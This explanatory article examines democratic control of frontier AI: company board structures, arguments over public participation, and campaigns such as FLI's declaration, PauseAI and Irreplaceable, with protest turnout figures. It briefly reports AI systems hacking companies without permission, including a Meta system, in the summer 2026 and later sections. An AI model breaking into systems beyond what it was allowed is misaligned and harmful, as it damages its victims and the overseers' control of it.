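# Democratic control of frontier AI: what citizens' movements have tried and what came of it

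## What would democratic control of frontier AI mean, and who controls it now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies able to train them. The five usually named are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. None of them is a public body. Civil society groups (charities, trade unions, faith bodies and local campaigns) have spent much of the 2020s trying to win the public a say over what these companies do.

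Democratic control would mean that the people AI affects have the power to make or overturn decisions about it, either directly or through institutions that answer to them. If a company surveys a million users and then does what it had planned anyway, it has consulted the public but kept control.

The decisions at issue include whether to train a more capable model, how to test it, which results would be bad enough to stop the work, when to release it and to whom, and who gets the money. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) go through the making of an AI system stage by stage and find choices at every stage that affected people could share in, starting with whether to build it. At present, they write, a small number of people make many of the consequential ones. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the board has the final say on whether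 a new model is released, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. By April 2026, as the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) noted in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), developers were restricting some of their most advanced systems to selected commercial customers. That may well have been prudent, but a few people inside companies made that choice about public risk.

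### Four things called "democratising AI"

Technology companies have talked about democratising AI for about a decade, but have mostly meant something other than control. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the term.

- **Wider use.** More people get to use the tools, because they are cheap and easy to operate. Microsoft promised in 2016 to take AI out of the ivory tower and make it accessible to all.
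- **Wider participation in development.** Outsiders help to build or modify models. More than a thousand volunteers around the world spent a year making BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, with French government funding.
- **Shared profits.** Taxes, a basic income or binding pledges spread the money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would commit in advance to donate part of its profits once they passed some large threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output.
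- **Shared governance.** A wider public gains influence over the decisions about use, development and profits.

Access to AI can spread widely without giving people more control over it. A tenant with a chatbot on her phone can write a better letter to her landlord, but she gains no say over the next model. Wider use and democratic governance can even conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI for drug discovery, which few people need and anyone with access could use to design toxins. A public that understood this might vote to license the tool to a few laboratories and share the medicines instead, making governance more democratic but use narrower. They conclude that governance takes precedence, since wider access has democratic value only if the people it affects want it. They recommend that anyone who just means "available to everyone" say "broad accessibility" instead of "democratization".

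Researchers use the word "democratisation" no more carefully than companies do. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a study of papers on language technology and machine learning, found that 75% of the papers that mentioned democratisation never gave its purpose and 59% never explained what would bring it about. When papers did give a purpose, it was mostly access and use.

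*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) takes a harsher view, calling shared governance of large models illusory because of the technical, organisational and energy demands of building them. It likens large AI to nuclear power, which only powerful bodies can run. But the comparison seems to partly support democratic control, because governments license reactors, inspect them and sometimes close them, as Germany did after years of public campaigning. The comparison rules out communities running frontier models for themselves, but not public authority over the companies that run them.

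### A ladder for measuring a say

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, published an eight-rung ladder for judging how much power residents really had in urban programmes. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials stage participation to educate or soothe people. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may hear and be heard, but nobody has to act on what they say. Residents have real power only on the top three: partnership, where they can bargain as equals; delegated power, where they can outvote the officials; and citizen control, where they can run the programme.

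Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) observe in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that most attempts at public participation in AI only inform or consult people. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, two public consultations drew more than 11,000 contributions from around the world. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, count this as progress in opening up AI governance, and perhaps it was, but the contributions informed the discussion without being binding. Residents near proposed data centres also report that companies consult them but rarely listen. IHRB calls this pattern extractive, meaning that the company collects information and keeps the power.

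Legal rules can also inform people without giving them power. Gaikwad and colleagues read North Carolina's rules for its own use of AI. One framework directs state agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right, so a resident who never gets the notice cannot invoke it. Such promises are also easy to withdraw. A 2024 US federal memorandum gave people notice and a way to opt out, and its replacement in April 2025 dropped both.

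Arnstein's ladder fits frontier AI imperfectly. Arnstein had in mind city districts, where it was reasonably clear who the residents were. A model released in California also affects people in other countries, who have no vote in the United States. The ladder also has no obvious rung for laws passed by an elected legislature, though these are surely one way for a public to hold power. And it measures how much power people have, not whether they use it well.

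### Who appoints the boards

A company's directors can hire and fire its chief executive, so the power to choose directors is a reasonable first test of who is in charge. Neither the public nor any official it elects can choose directors at any of the five companies.

Microsoft has a larger stake in OpenAI than the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, but only the Foundation appoints the board, according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but the buyers got little control. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors and the founders can elect the rest, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reported before the sale. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported Musk's share of SpaceX votes on the eve of the company's stock market listing.

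| Company | Who chooses the directors | Stakes and votes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Foundation 26% of the company, Microsoft 27% |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders can elect three | Seven founders together: 50.1% of shareholder votes |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent Alphabet, whose shareholders elect Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin: just over half of Alphabet's votes (2025) |
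| Meta | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg: about three-fifths of votes (2025) |
| xAI | Its parent SpaceX, whose shareholders elect SpaceX's board | Elon Musk: more than 82% of SpaceX's votes (June 2026) |

Unlike the other three, OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In both, a body with a mission also stands between the investors and the board. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in it, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, had joined them. But the trustees choose their own successors, so their independence from investors, though it has some value, does not make them accountable to the public.

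### The case for a public say

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue for changing this. They borrow the political theorist Iris Marion Young's idea that people live under domination when others can set the conditions of their lives and they have no reciprocal power over those others. Search engines and social media feeds already shape what people read and whom they meet, and few can realistically avoid them. They argue that if the designers of such systems don't answer to anyone who has to live with them, that is domination, even where the systems work well. On this view, the public should have a say whether or not its involvement improves the results.

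The experimental evidence that Wielinga and Buijsman cite is weaker than their philosophical argument. In a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide up goods. People thought the algorithm fairer after trying out other divisions and discussing them, but not after having its workings explained, even though 80% of the groups ended up changing nothing. People may value being heard for its own sake, or, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, they may have discovered that the algorithm's division was the best available. A company could also win goodwill with a consultation that changes nothing, which Arnstein put on the middle rungs of her ladder. Wielinga and Buijsman recognize this danger and insist that a voice counts only if decision-makers give it due weight.

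The other main argument is about incentives. A company earns revenue by releasing a model first, while much of any harm falls on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Seger and colleagues attribute the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill largely to BP's cost-cutting, and expect fierce competition to push AI developers towards similarly rash decisions. Some insiders share the worry. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, wrote on joining the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk, so his example supports outside pressure and inside reform about equally.

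### The case against, and the replies

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) argues against the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He makes five objections: such participation meets no real need for legitimacy; it duplicates existing governance; it uses up resources unjustly; it is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own; and it is the wrong remedy for the injustices, such as discriminatory software, that prompt the demand.

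The first two matter most for frontier AI. Himmelreich accepts that power needs democratic legitimation when it is coercive or pervades people's lives. But he argues that AI by itself never has that kind of reach, because it always operates inside an institution that already has the power in question. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a social network or a search engine has its reach only because of its algorithms, so the distinction between the AI and the institution fails. Himmelreich's argument looks strong for a welfare office that buys software, since the office already answers to a minister and the courts. It looks much weaker for a company deciding whether to train its next model, where the host institution is the company itself.

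Elected governments already regulate AI. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a count of US state AI laws that rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. They also cite a review of public records that could confirm agencies' compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements, though some agencies may have complied without leaving a public record. Wielinga and Buijsman add that even a well-enforced law settles only what it covers. Legislators who require watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, have not decided whether employers may replace translators with AI.

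The resource objection is harder to answer. The people with most at stake often lack the time, money and connections to take part, so participation can amplify those who already have a voice. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to govern AI systems, which takes less work than helping to design them. They concede that participation will be of limited use for some people, such as benefit claimants too ill to work, and that someone else will have to represent them.

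Himmelreich instead proposes making the administrative and executive side of government more democratic. That would count as democratic control in the sense given above, because it works through accountable institutions. The disagreement is therefore smaller than his title suggests, and is about whether those institutions can control frontier companies. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro doubt that they can, because governments struggle to hire people who understand the technology and so depend on the companies for advice at every step of making policy.

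Other sceptics say that the public does not understand AI well enough to govern it. This is true of model architecture, but much less true of the most important questions, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Those are questions of value as well as fact, and Publix argues that good collective decisions need more than technical expertise. Bachmann and colleagues would let people express preferences about a system's properties, such as its environmental impact, and have regulators or advocacy groups represent them on the technical detail.

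Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, worries about a version of democracy in which a majority, or people who claim to speak for it, decide on the true values and force everyone else to conform. A government that controlled the most capable models would have unusual means of doing this. The record of public bodies gives some support to this worry. Dutch authorities have used algorithms to select citizens for fraud checks, and civil servants in Dutch municipalities often introduced such systems on their own authority. Moving a decision from a company to a ministry does not necessarily give the public more say in it. Such a move would have to be accompanied by courts, protections for minorities and limits on what officials may do with a model.

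The last objection is that if voters slow down one country's companies, the lead will pass to countries with fewer scruples. That could be right, and it would be a serious loss. But a public could hear this argument and vote to go fast, so it counts against democratic control only if voters would ignore it or the procedure itself would take too long. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight sceptical arguments as plausible at first glance but mistaken, while granting that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

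### Where outsiders can push

Since outsiders cannot appoint these boards, they have to look for something the companies need and somebody else can withhold.

Legislation has the broadest reach because it can bind all five companies at once. Voters choose the legislators, though the companies and their investors can spend money on elections too. AI also needs data centres, which use land, water and electricity and usually need the consent of a local council or a utility regulator. Charity law applies mainly to OpenAI, and not to Meta. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, supervises charities and can object to what they do with their assets. Anyone who buys shares in a listed company may get a vote, but it counts for little if a founder holds most of the votes. Employees have more bargaining power, because skilled researchers are scarce and can refuse work, speak out or leave.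 Unions in other industries can negotiate over how employers use AI.

Protesters have no formal power over any of this and try to make it politically harder to ignore them. A citizens' assembly, in which residents chosen by lot hear evidence and make recommendations, has only as much power as the government or company that convenes it agrees to give. Public ownership would go furthest, since it could put a public body in the middle column of the table.

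## Who has organised, and what do they ask for?

Early campaigns over AI mostly concerned particular uses. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The next year San Francisco barred city agencies from using facial recognition. Unions objected to software that watched workers or set their pace. These campaigners wanted a police force or an employer to stop using a system, which a city council or a court could often order. They did not usually ask anyone to stop training larger models.

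In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US charity that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week earlier. FLI asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research.

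No laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. The companies invested heavily in infrastructure for larger models, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. Musk, who had predicted that the leading developers would ignore the letter, announced a competitor, xAI, four months after signing it.

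The heads of the laboratories were willing to sign something weaker that committed them to no specific action. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### Pauses, red lines and prohibitions

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht that same month to turn the letter's demand into a movement. Its leaders think that politicians have heard good arguments about AI risk but have no voters pressing them to act. They say Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, came to their conference in Brussels, agreed with them and asked for more public support. PauseAI wants a binding treaty to pause training of the most powerful general-purpose systems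 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

PauseAI forbids civil disobedience, and some supporters found this too timid. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes how two of them, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, met through the group and bonded over the idea of direct action. They later founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban.

At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced a call for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Red lines are things that AI must never do or that nobody may use it for. More than 200 politicians and scientists, ten of them Nobel laureates, signed the call. They suggested examples, such as designing biological weapons or impersonating people, but left the hard part, choosing the lines, to governments. This made the call easy to sign,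 since people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree about bioweapons. Within days Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It dropped the six-month period in the 2023 letter. The signatories instead wanted the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The second condition would give the public something close to a veto, which the 2023 letter had not, but FLI did not say how to establish buy-in, which could mean anything from an opinion poll to a vote in every legislature. In FLI's accompanying poll, 64% of Americans agreed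 that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, and 5% wanted it as fast as possible.

### New Orleans, January 2026

FLI's next document came out of a meeting at a Marriott in New Orleans at the end of January 2026. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, invited about 90 people. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials and organisers from the left of the Democratic Party. There had been an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. Some people helped with the draft remotely, including Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, who could not get to New Orleans.

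FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. It had included the industry in 2017, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the principles from its conference at Asilomar, California. Emilia Javorsky, an FLI director, told Nguyen that when companies attend such meetings, their view comes to dominate because of their size and money. That worry is reasonable, and it also makes people doubt consultations run by companies. But leaving companies out meant that nobody at the meeting would have to comply with the result, or had much reason to point out which parts could not work.

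The participants agreed quickly, and even the least popular position won the approval of 94% of them. But FLI had chosen them, and people who accept an invitation from a charity known for warning about AI are likely to share some of its worries. Javorsky recognised this problem and looked to a poll for confirmation. FLI surveyed 1,004 likely voters online, and 80% chose keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, while 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. The choice was lopsided because it included no downside to oversight, such as delays to new medicines. The more specific demand to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe got 69%.

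FLI published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. Its 33 principles range from an off-switch for powerful systems to criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. One repeats the superintelligence prohibition almost word for word. Another is that neither companies nor governments should decide on their own how AI changes work and public life, because such changes need "democratic support". The declaration does not specify whether a vote in a legislature would be enough or citizens would have to decide directly.

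The range of endorsers was unusual. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the teachers' federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America alongside the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. The count later reached 908 individuals and 313 organisations. The individuals included Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft.

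A signature on this declaration shows less support than it might seem to. According to the Future of Life Institute's own text of the declaration (2026), the signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles, and FLI alone wrote the preamble, which warns of a race to replace humans. FLI also at first listed the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, as a signatory, but the actual signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The institute attached its own statement, in which it asked for stronger bargaining rights and a worker voice in AI research, and cautioned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

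### The campaigns of summer 2026

By August 2026 campaigners could cite actual incidents. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) opens with a Meta AI system that had hacked a real company, the third such incident at a major developer in a few weeks. The petition, from an online campaigning organisation, is addressed to the European Commission, the European Parliament and the member states. It asks that companies prove their most powerful systems safe before they build or release them, and that the EU lead efforts towards a temporary pause. A trial version, WeMove Europe's *Stop rogue AI tech!* (2026), had asked the EU outright to legislate a pause.

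In the United States, veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org launched Irreplaceable on 28 August. The group promises to win "a say, a stake and a slowdown", meaning that ordinary Americans would decide how and where AI gets used, share in the economy it produces, and prevent systems that threaten human existence. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* proposes turning anger about electricity bills, data centres and layoffs into a coalition strong enough to get binding federal rules by January 2030. Within weeks the group was also demanding "Freeze AI Now" and organising a national walkout. The demand for an immediate freeze fits badly with the 2030 target, which may be too late if the danger is as near as some of the people the group quotes believe.

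The word "freeze" comes from the campaign against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* recalls the million people who gathered in New York in June 1982, and claims that Washington and Moscow then stepped back from the brink. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) also looks to that movement for lessons. The two governments never adopted the freeze, though they later signed arms treaties. They owned the weapons, whereas an AI freeze needs governments to stop private companies first and then reach agreement with one another.

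Several smaller groups also campaign on AI. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US election. Its ultimate goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Evitable exists to organise the public against the race to superintelligence, according to *My new nonprofit Evitable is hiring*. Both joined Irreplaceable's walkout as partners, along with National Nurses United and the consumer group Public Citizen.

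### How the demands differ

Calls for a "pause", "freeze" or "ban" differ in which activities they would stop, who would stop them and what would allow them to start again, though campaigners often use the three words interchangeably.

| Demand | Who makes it | Trigger | Enforcer | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | FLI's 2023 letter | Training a model more powerful than GPT-4 | The laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Time: at least six months |
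| Conditional ban | FLI's 2025 statement; the 2026 declaration | Developing superintelligence | Not named | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| Permanent ban | Stop AI | Developing superintelligence | Governments | Nothing |
| Red lines | The September 2025 call | Crossing a limit that governments have agreed | Governments and a new independent body | Nothing, unless governments redraw the lines |
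| Proof of safety | The European petition | A plan to build or release one of the most powerful systems | The EU, relying on independent evaluators | An accepted proof, for that system |
| Treaty | PauseAI | Training the most capable general-purpose systems | An international agency like the one for atomic energy | Knowledge of how to build them safely and under democratic control |
| AI as a common good | The European petition | Development of "transformative" AI | Not named | Nothing; it is a lasting change of purpose |

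None of these texts comes very close to proposing common ownership. The closest is the petition in the last row. The petitioners want people to develop AI together for human flourishing "rather than for investor profit", but they do not say who should hold the shares.

Requiring proof of safety puts the burden on the company, as drug licensing does. Drug researchers can follow patients and count deaths, but AI researchers have no comparable test for whether a system more capable than they are will stay under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting development, has suggested that finding a solution could take decades. A ban that lasts until companies prove safety might therefore last about as long as a permanent one. Supporters can reply that nobody should build a system until someone can show it is safe. They and their opponents then disagree mostly about how likely disaster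 is and how much medical progress and economic growth would be lost to the delay.

WeMove's petition also gives two different conditions for ending the pause. In one sentence the pause lasts until companies prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe, and in another it lasts until a global treaty is drafted. A treaty could be ready long before companies prove their systems safe, so a government that took up the petition would have to choose between the two conditions.

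### Present harms and extinction

Some of the sharpest critics of the 2023 letter had campaigned on AI for years. FLI had cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a co-author, and all three objected to how FLI used their work. Gebru and others complained that the letter was sensational and amplified a science-fiction scenario at the expense of problems that AI was already causing. Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," and argued that FLI treated questionable ideas as given and so set priorities that suited its own supporters.

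Attention and money are limited, so a legislator who spends a year on superintelligence may not get round to biased hiring software. Campaigners on present harms can also identify victims and name a remedy. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wants Congress to protect children and refuses to accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good one on social media. The journalist Karen Hao and her colleagues started the AI Resist List to track and reshape how institutions deploy AI. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Resist List*, she says local protests stalled more than $100 billion worth of data centres in 2025.

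Those who worry about extinction answer that there would be no second chance. A society can discover a biased algorithm, compensate the people it hurt and change the law, but it could do none of this after a lethal loss of control. So they want action before the evidence is conclusive. They can also cite people inside the companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said his personal estimate of the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade was above 10%. Such estimates are judgements, not measurements. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing because he resigned from Anthropic over it.

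The hacking incidents have made the two camps less distinct. An AI system that breaks into a company without permission harms a real victim now, which is one camp's concern, and is a small instance of what the other camp has been predicting. Both can support independent testing and legal liability for developers. The declaration combines their concerns, and Meredith Whittaker, a long-standing critic of surveillance by technology companies, signed it.

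People who fear extinction and people who fear concentrated power could still disagree about the remedy. Someone whose only concern was extinction might accept a monopoly on the most capable models by a few closely inspected companies. Someone who fears concentrated power would see this as a defeat. The declaration rules out both superintelligence and AI monopolies without ranking them, though lawmakers may have to.

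PauseAI's leaders also see a danger that a mass movement will drift, polarise or become simply anti-AI, and they list this among the strongest objections to their own work. Irreplaceable has taken that risk more willingly, since it recruits people by appealing to their concerns about electricity bills.

### Members and money

PauseAI says it has a presence in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters and volunteers. It ran on less than $600,000 in total over its first three years, and in 2026 it told potential donors that its money would last until October. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

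FLI is much larger and better funded. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and in 2021 it received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum network. It has more than 35 full-time staff. Hardin puts the budget of a single advertising campaign, run in five US states, at up to $8 million, more than thirteen times what PauseAI had ever spent. FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre and the businessman Frank McCourt helped to start the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations.

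Irreplaceable does not name its donors. Wise (2026), in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, reports that the campaign was offering organisers $2,000 a week and that one of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also worked for the Center for AI Safety. Irreplaceable originated at the center, according to an announcement on a forum for effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. Wise quotes a sceptic who calls the campaign astroturf, a paid imitation of a grassroots movement.

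Pay alone does not establish this. Unions and churches pay organisers too, and the students who walk out are real. Wise also discusses the crimes of Sam Bankman-Fried, a former donor to effective altruist causes, but those crimes have no evident bearing on Irreplaceable. The complaint about secrecy is better founded. A group that wants the public to decide about AI should disclose who funds its campaign, and wealthy donors can steer a movement by choosing which demands to fund.

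The groups with large memberships are the endorsers. The American Federation of Teachers has about 1.8 million members who pay dues and can vote out their leaders. This gives its endorsement a stronger democratic basis than any AI charity has, although Weingarten's signature is not the same as a member vote on superintelligence.

### What followed the signatures

The 2023 letter did not achieve its stated aim. FLI's supporters credit the letter with making governments pay attention, and in October 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, invited the institute to share its views with senators. But ChatGPT, released four months before the letter, was alarming politicians on its own, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

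The declaration has attracted far more people. In *Pro Human Declaration*, Ekō (2026) set out to collect a million names to deliver to policymakers and company executives, and it had passed that number by September. The text people signed there lists the declaration's five headings, including "Keeping Humans in Charge" and "Avoiding Concentration of Power". Hardly anyone opposes these in the abstract, and a legislator could not tell from the total how many signers want a halt to training.

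Weingarten never expected the declaration to be enough on its own. She described it to Nguyen as a way to hold together a coalition that could make lawmakers nervous, since her union alone could apply only so much pressure. The results in the first months were modest. Five days after the declaration's release, FLI announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed Florida's agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The arrangement is useful to the families concerned but does not limit frontier AI.

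On 15 September FLI brought the coalition to Washington for a day-long Pro-Human Assembly. Its purpose was to get Congress to work faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, Stan reports in *Hit the brakes* (2026). Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill for one. President Trump, however, wanted to accelerate AI, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026).

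The companies' language also changed that month. Amodei wrote on 12 September that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, which would still leave executives in control of the pace. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, links the industry's new mood to alarming AI-driven security breaches and to fears about where the technology was heading, which suggests that events influenced executives more than petitions did.

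At the time of the assembly, Weingarten could cite one signed commitment from a technology company. In direct negotiations with the teachers' unions, Microsoft had agreed to protect students' data from being used to train AI and to tell educators more about how the technology works.

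## What have marches, walkouts and civil disobedience achieved?

Two people came to the first protest by PauseAI's British supporters, held outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. One of them, Joseph Miller, now runs PauseAI UK and described the protest in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). An announcement that October, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, promised demonstrations in seven places in six countries. The next protest, advertised by Campaign for AI Safety (2023), was at Bletchley Park on 1 November, when the British government hosted the first international AI safety summit there. *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) reports that no PauseAI protest in Britain drew as many as 50 people until about the spring of 2025.

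### Counting the crowds of 2026

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with a new campaign, Pull the Plug. PauseAI wanted the heads of the AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. Pull The Plug's *About Us* says the campaign wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated the crowd at 300 at its peak, and PauseAI (2026) said more than 300. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer from the climate group remembered marching with "thousands", but the organisers' own figures rule that out.

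The main protest organiser in San Francisco has been Stop the AI Race, led by the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi. Campbell (2026) reported "dozens" of people at its March march (*SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*), while the group's sign-up page lists 189 attendees. Before the July march, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups (*Michael Trazzi's quick takes*). Hunter (2026) reported that hundreds attended (*Photos*).

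| Date (2026) | Place | Organisers' figure | Reporters' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | More than 300; 500 over the whole day | About 300 at the peak |
| 21 March | San Francisco | 189 | Dozens |
| 11 July | San Francisco | About 200 expected | Hundreds |
| 17 September | San Francisco | – | About two dozen |
| 20 October | OpenAI's office, San Francisco | – | About two dozen |
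| 21 November | London | About 1,000 (probably theirs) | – |
| 5 December | London | – | Hundreds |

The two smallest protests took place when public alarm was probably highest. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in early September, after the hacking incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. PauseAI protested at the gates of Downing Street. In San Francisco, Trazzi called a march for 17 September to demand that the mayor and the city's supervisors declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city. Torrez (2026) reports in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that about two dozen people attended.

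Trazzi's march drew only about two dozen people, probably because it took place on a Thursday morning with a few days' notice. All the crowds that reporters put in the hundreds gathered on Saturdays. The conservative blogger Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, treated that week's protests as a manufactured panic, but anyone able to manufacture one would surely have drawn a larger crowd.

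The national walkout on Tuesday 20 October was also handicapped by falling on a weekday, but it had much more organisation behind it. Irreplaceable organised it with 18 partner groups, and wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses, but reports about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI. The number of cities is therefore a bad guide to the number of people. If every site had drawn as many as OpenAI's office did, the national total would have been about 1,200. Other rallies may have been larger, though, and students may have preferred to walk out on their own campuses.

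Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that PauseAI's rally on 21 November was its largest so far, at around 1,000 people, but does not make clear who counted them. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds more from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. These marchers cared less about extinction. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, describes people worried about jobs and inequality. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* also lists surveillance, copyright and data centres as concerns, and calls for democratic oversight.

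Miller wrote in the spring that PauseAI UK's protests were doubling in size roughly every seven months. A reader replied that this overstated the growth, since about half of the February marchers had come with Pull the Plug and only about 150 were there for a pause. That objection was fair at the time, but if the November figure is right, protests have since grown faster than Miller claimed. At Miller's rate, the 300 marchers in February would have become about 700 by November. The September news probably explains much of the difference, so it would be rash to assume that growth will continue at this pace.

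### What protesters asked for and what they got

In September 2025 three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI fasted outside Anthropic in San Francisco for 30 days, according to Futurism. Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London for shorter periods. Neither company stopped developing models. The London protesters made a narrower demand, that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, commit to pausing if the other laboratories did the same. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis said he would be open to that.

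Stop the AI Race presents Hassabis's statement as an answer to its demand. It may have been, but the only evidence is that the statement came after the demand. The statement also requires nothing of Hassabis until every competitor agrees. Trazzi himself complains that chief executives talk about what they expect to do without committing to it. A conditional promise could still be worth something if all the other companies made it too, since each says it cannot stop alone. This is why the marchers in March and July took the same demand to the other companies.

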